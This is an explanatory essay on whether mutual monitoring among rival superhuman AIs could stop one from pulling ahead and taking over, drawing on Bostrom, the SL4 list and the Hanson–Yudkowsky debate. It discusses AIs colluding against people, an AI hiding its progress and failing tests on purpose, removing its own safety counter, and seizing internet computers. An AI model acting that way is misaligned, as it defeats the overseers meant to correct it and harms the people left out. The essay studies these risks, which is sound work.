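# Rival superhuman AIs and the single runaway winner: can mutual monitoring prevent it?

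## The argument for a runaway winner and what monitoring would have to do

A runaway winner is an AI system that has outgrown its rivals so far that they can no longer restrain it, and from then on only its values count. One could emerge in a world with several AI systems, each with greater general intelligence than any human, if one system began to pull ahead. To prevent this, the other systems, or the people who run them, would have to notice the growing lead and stop it while they still could.

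Early writers called an AI of this sort a transhuman mind, and most later ones call it a superintelligence. Both tend to speak of a "lead", which can mean either a head start or a capability gap. A head start is how much earlier one system or project reaches a given level of ability than the next. A capability gap is the difference in ability between two systems at one moment. A follower can stay six months behind for years, but the capability gap may be small while progress is slow and large once it is fast.

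Some have proposed mutual monitoring to prevent a runaway winner. Rival systems, or their developers, would observe one another and report or stop dangerous conduct. Whether this could work depends a good deal on how a leader would gain an advantage that its rivals couldn't overcome.

### Five premises

The argument that one system would get away, if nobody intervened, has five premises:

1. Progress in AI feeds on itself.
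2. AI systems differ slightly in speed, design or starting date.
3. The capability gap between the leader and the others therefore widens.
4. Beyond some gap, the leader can dominate the rest.
5. The leader's values then decide what happens to everyone.

In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that makes the next AI more capable. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) described a system's rate of improvement as the skilled design effort that goes into it divided by how hard it is to improve. At first people supply nearly all the effort. As the system gets better it supplies more, and at a point Bostrom calls the crossover, it contributes more than its developers and the rest of the world together. After that, each gain in ability also increases the effort behind the next one. Progress still slows if improvements become harder to find faster than the system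 gets better at finding them. Bostrom thought a slow rise less likely than a fast or medium-paced one, but he did not rule it out, and he conceded that nobody had a good picture of how the difficulty changes near the human level.

The premise about small differences is a much weaker assumption. Bostrom made very rough estimates of how long the loser took to catch up in six technology races between the Cold War superpowers. The estimates ranged from one month, for human spaceflight, to 60 months, for missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb about 49 months after the United States. Bostrom expected lags of this kind to persist unless competitors deliberately coordinated, because some projects have better staff or happen on a better idea.

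Bostrom explains how a modest lag can turn into a large gap by comparing the rivals to two cyclists on a steep hill. The distance between them is small on the way up and grows suddenly when the first rider crosses the top and starts down the other side. In his example, an AI needs nine months to get from the human level to the crossover and three more to become strongly superintelligent, and the second project starts six months after the first. Both projects are on the way up for three months, but the leader becomes strongly superintelligent in month 12, while the follower, still six months behind, does not reach the crossover until month 15.

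The timetable leaves out copying. Followers learn from leaders by reading their papers, hiring their staff or stealing their work, and this tends to narrow the gaps between projects. Bostrom accepts this but adds a reservation, again using cycling as an analogy. A rider close behind the leader is sheltered from the wind, but loses that shelter by dropping too far back. A project that falls far enough behind may likewise be unable to use the leader's discoveries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger view, which it calls the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect that once AI systems do most or all AI research, any gap can only grow, so that even a small lead becomes insurmountable. That follows only if copying by then does little to help followers catch up.

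The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that it would. In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he pointed out that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better method still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a ten-thousandfold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Christiano compares the leader with the whole world, whereas Bostrom's cyclist only has to beat the next rider. Which comparison is right depends on whether the followers pool their strength, and mutual monitoring is one way they might do so.

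The argument that a more capable AI could dominate the world depends on what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. In chapter 5 of the book, he defines it as a superiority in technology and other respects great enough for the leading project "to achieve complete world domination". The advantage is relative to everyone else's abilities, so the same machine might have it in one world but not in another. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a website of the effective altruism movement, illustrates this with a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. A group of rivals could therefore prevent any member from taking over the world but still fail to stop one from destroying it.

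Great ability does not automatically bring a decisive strategic advantage either. Grace imagines an AI whose copies can together do more than all of humanity but work for many different owners. The copies do not act as a unit, so their combined ability need not give anyone that advantage.

An actor that could dominate the others might still choose not to. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to take over the world. Bostrom argues that most of the things that restrain human organizations in such a position would matter less to a superintelligent AI. Human organizations dislike large gambles, their conspirators have to fear a smaller conspiracy among themselves, and conquest takes a ruinous amount of resources. A single unified agent has no inner faction to fear, and a large enough technological lead would let it win with few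 resources.

What the leader would do with its power depends on whose values guide it. Amadori and colleagues describe two views of this. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" assume that the operators keep control of their superintelligence, and so it would follow the values of a company or a government. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" expect the operators to lose control, so that the AI's own goals prevail. Bostrom argues that high intelligence does not guarantee humane goals. A superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi, and it would still have reason to acquire resources without limit and to remove anyone who might interfere.

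These premises call for different kinds of evidence. Observers can at least begin to measure whether progress feeds on itself, how far systems differ and whether the gap widens. Whether a leader can dominate is a question of power, which depends on the others' defences, alliances and weapons as much as on the leader's intelligence, so measuring the leader alone cannot settle it. The last premise concerns values: what the leader wants, who gave it those wants, and how much of what other people care about would survive if it got its way. Advocates of mutual monitoring can accept that progress feeds on itself and that the gap tends to widen, but they hope to intervene before the gap is large enough for the leader to dominate.

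### One power or several

A leader that used a decisive strategic advantage to suppress its rivals would create a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine would all qualify. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom instead described a singleton as some form of agency that can solve all major global coordination problems.

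Bostrom allows that a singleton could arise without any winner, through the spread of a moral code whose followers favour one another and enforce compliance. If enough agents join and monitoring is feasible, the rest may find it in their interest to join too. By this definition, a pact among AIs strict enough to hold every member in check could itself be a singleton, so a world can avoid a runaway winner and still end up with a singleton. Whether that would be good or bad depends on the singleton. Bostrom thought that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form one eventually, and he warned that if it turned out badly, there would be no healthier society outside it to compete with it or take in its refugees.

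The alternative is a multipolar outcome, a lasting state in which several powerful AIs, or their owners, share power. Bostrom did not assume that this would end well either. In one of his scenarios, machine workers become so cheap to copy that wages fall below what a human needs to live on, while people who own capital grow immensely rich. Rival AIs might keep one another in check in such a world without helping people who have only their labour to sell. He also thought that a multipolar world might later merge into a singleton.

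Monitoring could also fail through collusion, in which AIs cooperate against the interests of the people who rely on them to check one another. This may require only that a watcher see misconduct and keep quiet. In *AI risk model*, Sotala (2016) doubted that people could play superintelligent AIs off against each other, and thought the AIs were more likely to manipulate the people. He also observed that when one developer builds several AIs that share goals and exchange information freely, the difference between many AIs and one AI with many parts becomes a matter of degree. Having such systems watch one another might provide little more of a check than having a single system watch itself.

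### What a monitor has to do

In a talk at Stanford in October 2007, Stephen Omohundro, who works on self-improving AI, said that humans would probably be too slow to monitor AIs, "but AIs could monitor AIs", according to a transcript that a reader posted in the discussion under Grace's post. He imagined a large population of AIs and humans under a common constitution, in which each member has an interest in stopping whoever breaks it. To restrain a leader, the monitors would have to see its growth, understand it, be willing to report or act, be able to stop the leader, and do all of this in time.

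Monitors have to detect an AI's growth before they can respond to it, and that growth can be hidden. Bostrom thought that a state could probably keep track of the leading AI project by watching the few with the most resources, but that a project designed to be secret from the start might pass for an ordinary software company. An AI that expects its progress to alarm its developers also has a reason to underreport that progress and to fail some of the harder tests on purpose.

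Access is of little use to a monitor that cannot understand what it finds. Bostrom expected that only careful analysis of a suspect project's code would reveal its purpose, and that there would be too few skilled analysts to examine more than a handful of projects. This problem gets worse as the gap between the leader and its followers widens, because followers who can no longer understand the leader's advances well enough to copy them may also be unable to judge how dangerous those advances are.

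A monitor that understands what another AI is doing may still not report it. A night-shift worker who sees a friend go home early often keeps quiet, particularly if he hopes for the same favour next week. An AI that stayed silent for similar reasons would be colluding. Human institutions also have reasons to stay silent. Bostrom mentions industries that lobby to protect a profitable business and scientists who unite against critics of their field. Even a clear warning may be ignored. Before the United States began its atomic bomb project, the physicist Leó Szilárd had to persuade Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt.

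Rivals that detect a leader pulling ahead may still lack the power to stop it. Bostrom notes that a government could nationalize a dangerous project on its own territory, but against a project abroad it might have only espionage, threats or force, and force is a poor option when the host country can hit back. Rival AIs also become less able to stop the leader as the capability gap grows, and by definition they can no longer do so once it has a decisive strategic advantage.

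All this has to happen before the leader is out of reach. Bostrom remarks that a project which watches its rival closely and sees that it has found a better approach may still need many months to switch to that approach. In his timetable, the leader needs only three months to get from the crossover to strong superintelligence. A monitor with the power to shut the leader down might do so in that time, but one that has to catch up first would not.

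No single monitor has to do all the work. AIs, companies and governments could divide it, much as auditors find a shortfall in a bank's accounts and a regulator closes the bank. But every handover takes time and gives someone another chance to ignore the problem. The eight cases that follow are two debates, the present race among laboratories, a pair of proposed designs, two sets of experiments, an incident, and the arrangements among states and companies. The same two questions apply to each: which of the five requirements could the monitors meet, and how large a head start could they allow and still prevent a runaway winner?

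## The 2004 mailing-list dispute over one AI or several

In May 2004, subscribers to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence, argued over whether building several AIs would be safer than building one. Mark Waser wanted several, so that the others could correct any that went wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the number made no difference. The short, rather testy exchange raised two problems for any plan in which AIs check one another: the AIs might all fail together, or they might make peace with one another on terms that exclude humans.

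Both men were discussing what the list called Friendly AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) had used the term for AIs that make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. Such an AI might also rewrite itself, including its goals.

Waser imagined a Friendly AI that thinks of an apparent improvement to its goals, tests it, finds nothing wrong and adopts it. Circumstances then change unexpectedly, and the new goals would now be catastrophic for the human race. Three other Friendly AIs, in close touch with the first, have not made the same change. They see the danger and outvote the altered AI, which is mistaken but still mostly Friendly, and it returns to its old goals or amends the new ones. Waser regarded this as ordinary good engineering because it builds in redundancy and avoids a single point of failure, and argued that societies likewise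 do better when they let people disagree.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: One or more AIs??*, answered with a letter he had written a year earlier to Eric Drexler, who wrote *Engines of Creation*. In it he argued that people draw a sharp line between individuals and groups because human minds cannot merge and human wants tend to refer to the person who has them. Two hungry people with one loaf are rivals because each wants to eat it himself, but two AIs that both want the world to contain as many paperclips as possible have nothing to quarrel over. If they pool their memories and processors, it is hard to say whether they are still two. Yudkowsky concluded that the real challenge was getting a physical system to work out what is morally right, and that this was equally hard however many minds one counted in the system.

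### Merging the messengers

The letter answers Waser's appeal to redundancy with a story. A culture that relies on runners to carry messages learns never to send just one with anything urgent, because knees give out and hearts fail. Then a new sort of messenger arrives, who can merge with others of his kind. Two of them can combine into one messenger with two of every part, who stops only if both copies of the same part fail. With two separate runners, if one has a bad knee and the other a bad stomach, neither arrives, even though they have a good knee and a good stomach between them.

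If a messenger has three parts, each part fails 10% of the time, and any failure stops him, he succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of the time. Two separate messengers both fail 0.27 × 0.27, or about 7%, of the time, so at least one gets through 93% of the time. In the merged messenger, both copies of a given part fail only 1% of the time, so he succeeds 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 97%, of the time. He can never do worse than the two separate messengers, because any combination of failures that stops him would have stopped both of them.

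Yudkowsky made a stronger claim, that a merged pair would probably be much more reliable than a dozen separate runners, and that a merged group of four might be more reliable than a thousand. This is false when each messenger has only three parts, since even three separate runners succeed 98% of the time, more often than the merged pair. It becomes true when each messenger has many parts that can fail. The table compares three parts with a hundred, again with a 10% failure rate for each part.

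| Messengers sent | Success with 3 parts | Success with 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 0.003% |
| Two, separate | 93% | 0.005% |
| Two, merged | 97% | 37% |
| Twelve, separate | over 99.99% | 0.03% |
| Four, merged | 99.97% | 99% |
| A thousand, separate | over 99.99% | 2.6% |

In January 2004 another member of the list, Ben Goertzel, suggested dispersing AIs across the universe, because an AI with a 20% or even a 1% chance of being Friendly might be much easier to build than one with a 99.99% chance. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Dispersing AIs throughout the universe*, replied that "to get a 1% chance you must solve 99% of the problem". He compared it to trying to build a machine with a 1% chance of being an internal combustion engine. Someone who doesn't know how an engine works will not get one by building a hundred machines. Yudkowsky evidently thought that each AI built without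 solving most of the problem would be almost certain to fail, so building more of them would hardly help.

The messenger story leaves out faults that nobody notices. A runner with a bad knee stumbles, and in the merged messenger the other knee takes over, but a runner with the wrong address runs normally to the wrong house. If a merged messenger carries two addresses and they differ, he knows that one is wrong but not which, so he needs a third. An AI's goals are more like the address than the knee, because an AI with a bad goal may work as smoothly as one with a good goal. Finding the error requires comparing several versions of the goals that different people or methods arrived at separately. With three versions, each independently wrong 10% of the time, two or more are wrong 2.8% of the time.

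The three versions could run in three separate AIs or in three partitions of one. Waser argued that an AI with enough internal partitions should count as several AIs, and that one with too few partitions needed more. If he was right, he and Yudkowsky disagreed less about the number of AIs than either thought. Both designs rely on redundancy and fail if the redundant parts share the same error.

### Testing the vote

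Suppose each of Waser's four AIs adopts a disastrous goal 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority requires at least three AIs. Exactly three err 0.36% of the time and all four err 0.01% of the time, so a wrong majority forms about 0.4% of the time, compared with 10% for a single AI. This makes the vote look like a very large improvement.

Some of that improvement depends on how ties are settled. About 4.9% of the time, exactly two of the four AIs err and the vote is tied. If a tie sends everyone back to the old goals, it does no harm. If an altered AI may keep its new goals unless a majority objects, a tie is as bad as a defeat, and the vote fails 5.2% of the time. Waser's example has only one AI in error, so he did not have to say which rule he wanted.

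Independence matters more than the tie rule. If there is also a 5% chance of a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes all four AIs go wrong together, the vote fails in that 5% of cases and in 0.4% of the rest, or about 5.4% of the time. Adding voters hardly helps. With nine AIs, independent errors produce a wrong majority in only about one case in a thousand, but the vote still fails slightly more than 5% of the time.

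The 5% is only an assumption, but such a fault could arise in several ways. The four AIs might have the same developers, who misunderstood something about human values, or they might run on the same flawed hardware. Waser's requirement that they stay in close communication could also cause one. An AI that found an apparent improvement to its goals would tell the others, who would run the same tests and get the same reassuring results. All four might then adopt the change before new circumstances exposed the flaw. If they kept their discoveries to themselves, they would stay more diverse, but they would also be slower to notice that one of them had gone wrong.

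Even so, the arithmetic favours Waser. A single AI exposed to both kinds of fault would go wrong 14.5% of the time, against 5.4% for the four. But more than nine tenths of the remaining risk comes from the common fault, which voting does not reduce. Reducing it requires a better account of what Friendliness is and how to build it, and Yudkowsky thought Waser was trying to avoid that work.

The vote also works only if the loser accepts the result. Waser stipulated that the altered AI was still mostly Friendly, so it would listen to the others and change back. An AI whose goals had shifted further would judge the vote by its new goals and see changing back as a mistake. The other three would then have to force it, and Waser did not say how.

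Yudkowsky had met the same difficulty in 2001 when he designed a check to go inside a single AI. The AI would count its own improvements. If it normally made 1,000 a day, it would stop improving itself after 50,000 that no programmer had approved, and at 51,000 it would save its state and shut down. He called this a makeshift. The counter would miss a few large improvements that had the effect of many small ones, and an AI able to read its own code might innocently mistake the counter for a bug and remove it. He concluded that "beyond a certain point, safeguards must be cooperative", meaning that the AI's own goals have to give it a reason to keep them. This also applies to a committee of AIs, unless the committee is strong enough to overrule a member that resists.

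Waser's four AIs can meet most of the requirements for a monitor. They see the altered AI's conduct because they are in constant contact with it, they understand it because they are much like it, and they are willing to object because they are Friendly. But the altered AI has no head start in his scenario, since its goals have changed and its capabilities have not. If the change had also made it quicker at improving itself, the others would have understood a little less of it each day and might have been unable to enforce a late vote.

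### Paperclips and staples

The vote assumes that most of the AIs are already Friendly. Yudkowsky's letter also considers AIs that are indifferent to people. He imagines two "thermostat AIs", so called because a very simple rule decides what they want. One wants only paperclips and the other only staples. If they are about equally strong, they have good reason not to fight and may well agree to divide the solar system.

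Suppose there are 100 units of resources, of which people use 10 and two rival AIs hold 45 each. A war between the AIs would destroy 30 units and leave the winner with 70, so at even odds each can expect 35. Peace gives each AI 45 if they respect human property and 50 if they split it between them, so both prefer to split it. Their rivalry has prevented a war and kept either from ruling alone, but people have still lost everything.

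If people could destroy more than 10 units while defending themselves, the AIs would gain nothing by attacking. But the same threat would deter a single AI that wanted both paperclips and staples, since it too would be risking more than 10 units to gain 10. Yudkowsky concluded that humans are no safer with two indifferent AIs, or a thousand, than with one. In 2022, he was still arguing that superintelligent AIs would be able to coordinate with one another in ways that left people out.

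He thought people find this hard to believe because of how they reach agreements. Humans evolved among rivals of roughly equal strength, where a sense of fairness was an advantage. They still have that sense when it brings no advantage, just as they still like sugar and fat where food is plentiful. As a result, they often extend the protection of the law to those who could not have demanded it, though they have done so slowly and incompletely, and some groups waited a very long time for the vote. A thermostat AI has no such instinct. It would calculate what it could gain from each possible agreement, and the "fair" solution it found would be to divide the universe equally between paperclips and staples.

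This is awkward for any scheme that relies on AIs to uphold a common law out of self-interest, such as Omohundro's constitution for AIs and humans. If the strong members need only one another's consent, they might prefer to amend the constitution so that it no longer covers the weak ones.

Yudkowsky's argument has at least one gap. He asks why a threat that works against two AIs would not work against one, but some threats, such as joining a rival, need a second AI. If the paperclip AI and the staple AI are so evenly matched that human support would decide a war, people can offer their 10 units to whichever side promises to protect them. Each AI then has some reason to promise more than the other.

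This gives people a chance, but the AIs can foresee the auction and agree beforehand that neither will take part, and they may be better than people at checking each other's promises. An AI that accepts human help against its rival could also break its word once the rival is gone. Human support would not matter if the AIs were far stronger than everyone else. Kaj Sotala's doubt that people could play superintelligent AIs off against one another seems reasonable, though less so while AIs still depend on people for power stations, chip factories and legal permission to operate.

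*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the bargain, between parties of unequal strength. In the scenario, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, races DeepCent, a fictional Chinese one whose models are about six months behind in mid-2026. China then has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, and a group of companies led by DeepCent uses almost half of that, or a little under 6% of the world total. Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote an ending in which the race continues, then added a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises.

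The scenario also includes a deal between the American AI and the Chinese AI. People in either country might see the deal as the end of an arms race, and they might be right. By Yudkowsky's argument, whether it was good news would depend on whether either AI valued people for their own sake. If neither did, the governments could formally be at peace while the AIs divided the future between themselves. If only one did, people would get whatever that AI was able and willing to win for them.

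### Whose values count

If one system can impose its will on all the others, only that system's morality matters. This may seem to imply that developers should put all their effort into the values of the most capable AI.

That holds for a runaway winner. If a leader can defeat its rivals without losing anything, it doesn't need to offer them anything, and their values affect the future only if the leader happens to care about them. But a leader can be ahead of its rivals without being able to defeat them that easily.

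Suppose two AIs compete for 100 units of resources, a war would again destroy 30, and both sides know each other's chances of winning. The simplest assumption about bargaining is that each AI gets at least what it could expect from a war and that they share equally what peace saves. If they are equally strong, each expects 35 from a war, adds half of the 30 saved, and ends up with 50. If the leader would win 80% of the time, it expects 56 from a war and the follower 14, so peace gives them 71 and 29. Even a follower that is certain to lose gets 15, because the leader would rather give up 15 than lose 30 in a war. The follower gets nothing only if the leader is certain to win without destroying anything.

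So the follower's values keep some weight until the leader is sure to win and can win with little loss. This is close to the point at which Bostrom would say the leader had a decisive strategic advantage. DeepCent's small share of computing power might still give it considerable leverage in negotiations if it could do serious damage, but very little if OpenBrain's AI could disable it without a fight.

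If several AIs are roughly equal in power, it matters how many of them have humane values. Suppose there are ten, and each has an independent 30% chance of valuing people for their own sake. The chance that all ten lack humane values is 0.7^10, or about 2.8%, so the chance that at least one has them is about 97%. With a single AI that controls everything, the chance is 30%. This is probably the best argument for having several AIs, even if one accepts what Yudkowsky wrote about paperclips and staples. The bargain he describes leaves people out because none of the AIs involved cares about them, but with ten AIs, at least one probably would.

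But if each of ten AIs has a 30% chance of being humane, the humane ones can expect to hold only 30% of the power, the same as with a single AI that has a 30% chance of being humane. Having ten AIs spreads the risk without improving the average. Humane AIs form a majority of six or more only about 5% of the time, and about 15% of the time at most one is humane.

Whether spreading the risk is worthwhile depends on how much people need. *Don't put all your eggs in one basket*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a servant who has to bring a cook 50 eggs. If he makes five trips with ten eggs each and the cook needs only 30, he can drop two baskets and still bring enough. If the cook needs all 50, every extra trip is another chance to fail, and it may be better to carry everything at once. Suppose each trip succeeds 90% of the time, however many eggs he carries. Five trips deliver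 at least 30 eggs 99% of the time but all 50 only 59% of the time, while a single trip delivers all 50 eggs 90% of the time.

If a tenth of the solar system would be ample for people to live well in, one humane AI out of ten may be enough, and ten AIs are much safer than one. A humane AI could even do better than its share of the power suggests by trading distant stars it cares little about for the Earth, provided its rivals want nothing in particular there. But its concern for people could also be a weakness, because a rival without that concern could threaten to harm them to force concessions.

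If any one AI could destroy everybody, all ten have to be safe, so ten AIs are far worse than one. If each has a 30% chance of being humane, the chance that all ten are is about six in a million. Not every AI without humane values would want to destroy people or be able to, but some might. Yudkowsky had a similar worry in 2001. He expected that with enough computing power, developers could produce an AI quickly through a sort of artificial evolution, but that this would make Friendliness harder to achieve. A project that ignored Friendliness would then finish first, so people would have to hope that no project cheated. He thought humanity might survive this with ten leading projects but not with a hundred. If each project has a 1% chance of cheating, the chance that none cheats is 90% with ten projects and only 37% with a hundred.

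The 97% figure rests on several assumptions, and independence is again the weakest. It assumes that each developer has a separate 30% chance of getting the values right. But the 30% might instead be the chance that a method they all share works. In that case either all ten AIs are humane or none is, and the chance that at least one is humane is only 30%. Goertzel's dispersed AIs would have had the same problem, however far apart they were, if their builders had all worked from the same theory. When developers copy one another's training methods, the true figure is presumably somewhere between 30% and 97%.

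The calculation also assumes that an AI either has humane values or lacks them, and that the ten stay equally powerful. If one becomes a runaway winner, the chance that its values are humane is 30% again. The calculation doesn't rule out alliances either. On average there would be three humane AIs and seven others, and the seven might combine against the three. They would have no special reason to do so if their aims were as different as making paperclips and making staples, but they might share a grievance against the humane AIs. For instance, the humane AIs might be the only ones that insisted on leaving the Earth alone.

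People could improve the odds by giving more computing power to the AIs with humane values. If three of ten AIs were humane, doubling their resources would raise the humane share from 30% to 46%. But people would have to know which three to choose. Yudkowsky doubted in 2001 that inspectors could determine this by checking a list of design features. He thought an inspector could establish that a project used a certain architecture, but would struggle to show that its programmers had been honest with themselves when they explained their aims to the AI.

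### Whether competition could make AIs humane

In the discussion so far, the AIs' values have been fixed from the start. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, suggested in a talk at a San Diego workshop in December 2025 that competition among AIs might itself give rise to values people would recognize. He expected a future with perhaps trillions of AIs and no runaway winner, mainly because most real-world efforts bring diminishing returns, whereas an AI that improved itself without limit would need steady or growing returns. His argument is therefore of little help in working out how rivals could stop a runaway if returns did not diminish.

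Many people expect fierce competition to destroy values. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* is the best-known statement of this fear, and Millidge takes it as his starting point. AIs can copy themselves quickly, so they might multiply until resources were scarce. An AI that spent anything on kindness or art would then lose ground to one that spent everything on growth, and eventually only the second kind would be left.

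Millidge responds with the example of plankton, which compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no one kind has displaced the rest. An organism has limited energy and cannot be best at everything, and each new species creates openings for others. When one species becomes very common, its competitors also gain more by specializing against it, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Millidge compares it to a coalition that forms against anyone about to take over, which is what advocates of mutual monitoring hope rival AIs would do. The process doesn't require the species to agree on anything, but it takes many generations, and the rivals of a leading AI might not have that long.

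Diversity alone does not produce kindness, but Millidge argues that human values came out of competition too. People who cooperate can defeat people who fight alone, so natural selection favoured affection and friendship. Cooperation lasts only if somebody punishes cheats, which anger drives people to do, and envy helps to stop any one person from becoming too powerful. Societies later turned these feelings into ideas such as honour, duty and justice, and taught them to children. Many other animals have versions of the same feelings, so Millidge thinks a society of AIs might develop them as well.

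He lists the conditions under which this could happen. The AIs would need roughly equal power and something to gain from dealing with one another. They would have to communicate well, remember who had cheated, and expect to meet again. Cheating would also have to be possible, since many human values exist to prevent it. And it would have to take too much effort to work out in every case whether cheating would be worthwhile. A rule such as "do not steal" saves a person from working this out each time.

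Millidge doubted that AIs would meet all of these conditions. The most capable AI might be so far ahead that it had no need to cooperate, although he pointed out that it would need far more strength to overpower all its rivals together than to overpower any one of them. AIs might merge instead of trading, as Yudkowsky's messengers did. Each might care about only one thing, which would leave them little to trade. They might also be clever enough to calculate the best moment to betray a partner, and so would cooperate only as long as it benefited them and never acquire a value such as loyalty.

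This last possibility considerably weakens the argument, and it doesn't require superintelligence. Ordinary people drop a habit once it stops serving them, as a commuter who always takes the same train will switch when the timetable changes. Competition rewards an AI for acting like a friend when that is useful, but gives it no evident reason to remain one after the situation changes. People who worry about losing human values are concerned with lasting friendship.

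Evolution might also have solved the same problems in other ways. A group of animals must deal with cheats somehow, but what its members feel when they do could be quite different from human anger. A group of AIs that could inspect or copy one another might need nothing like anger.

A more serious objection is that AIs could develop all of these values and apply them only to one another. Millidge's first condition, roughly equal power, would hold among the AIs but probably not between the AIs and humans. Human cooperation developed among creatures of similar strength and has done little for other species. Companies keep promises and guard their reputations, but a world of companies without people would not be worth much to anyone. The two thermostat AIs could become honest trading partners and still divide up the resources people were using.

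Mutual monitoring might even work against the process Millidge describes. He remarked that AIs might be able to read one another's minds directly, which would make deception almost impossible. Such AIs would be well placed to notice a rival planning to break away. They would also have little need for honour, or for anger at cheats, because cheating would be so hard. If people wanted these AIs to be humane, developers would have to build them that way from the start.

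## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on whether one project could outrun the world

Votes, bargains and competition among AIs all require several AIs of roughly comparable strength. In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued over whether such a group would ever exist. They wrote a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias and debated live in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a transcript of the live debate and some later essays.

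Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive this century and speed up growth enormously. Hanson guessed that the world economy, which now takes about 16 years to double, might then double in a week to a month. They disagreed about where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky thought that one AI in one project might go from unremarkable to far beyond everything else within weeks or even hours, which he called going "FOOM". Hanson thought that many AIs, companies and people would grow together by trading with and copying one another. A leader would then usually have rivals close enough to notice and restrain it, whereas in Yudkowsky's scenario there might be no such rivals left by the time anyone noticed.

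### A company that improves its own tools

In "Fund UberTool?", Hanson began by imagining a company that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. The company plans to keep improving them in private until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had been large enough to change the world economy's growth rate.

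The closest real case Hanson knew was the project of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had its tools years before anyone else and used them to make better ones, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded in "Friendly Teams" that a few key insights are seldom enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of makers and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have seen a modern computer.

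Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because too little of what his team produced helped the team produce more. A mouse lets a programmer work faster but doesn't change his brain, whereas an AI that improved its own way of thinking would be changing what it uses to make improvements.

Hanson also looked at how far earlier winners had pulled ahead. The form of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated every other form, but the first farmers and the first industrialists gained far less over their neighbours. He attributed their smaller advantage mainly to leaks, since people could see what the innovators were doing and copy it. He listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The gap widens if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or if one win makes the next easier. It narrows if competitors share standards, buy from one another, own shares in one another or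 cannot keep secrets. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added "trust-busting", effectively a form of mutual monitoring, in which the other competitors or some outside authority limit any one competitor's power. He noted that its success would depend on how well they could monitor and how quickly they could enforce.

### An AI that redesigns itself

In "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky explained feedback with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $30 after three years. An owner who uses it to buy more bonds earns interest on the interest, so the holding grows exponentially. When the interest is spent, the total received is y = mt, where m is the yearly payment. When it is reinvested, the holding y follows dy/dt = my, where m is now the interest rate, and grows as e^(mt).

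Yudkowsky thought that history so far had lacked one important loop of this kind. Natural selection improved brains, and brains produced knowledge, but people did not use that knowledge to redesign their brains. Progress accelerated anyway. An AI that could rewrite its own methods of thought would complete the loop.

Yudkowsky had once asked what would happen if computing power doubled every eighteen months and computers then took over the research. On the simplest assumption, the first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes nine months, the third four and a half, and infinitely many doublings fit into three years. By 2008 he considered this naive and did not think anyone could calculate the course of a real case, but he still thought a self-improving AI would either stall or improve extremely fast. He compared improvements to neutrons in a pile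 of uranium. If each neutron releases 0.9994 more on average, the chain reaction produces about 1,700 neutrons and dies out. If each releases 1.0006, the reaction grows until something stops it. Steady progress at a pace comfortable for humans would require returns to diminish at almost exactly the right rate.

Every self-improving program anyone had seen had stalled. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko improved some of its own rules of thumb, and those rules found a few more improvements before the process stopped. Yudkowsky argued that Eurisko was far too weak to keep improving itself. That may be right, but it means his evidence for runaway self-improvement came from argument and biology, not from any program.

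In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky added that an AI might suddenly obtain more hardware, whereas the brains of our ancestors took about five million years to grow fivefold. He imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and needs fifty years to carry out the improvements it has already planned. It then breaks into poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents many more. Even if ten thousand times the computing power makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, the planned improvements take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement benefits from all the new machines.

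Hanson found the mathematics unpersuasive because anyone can get an explosion by modeling two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else. In real economies dozens of things speed each other up at once, and the total has nearly always grown exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. The omissions matter in the chip example too. If nine of the eighteen months are spent building factories, which faster researchers cannot speed up, then no doubling takes less than nine months, and the explosion becomes exponential growth at no more than twice the old rate.

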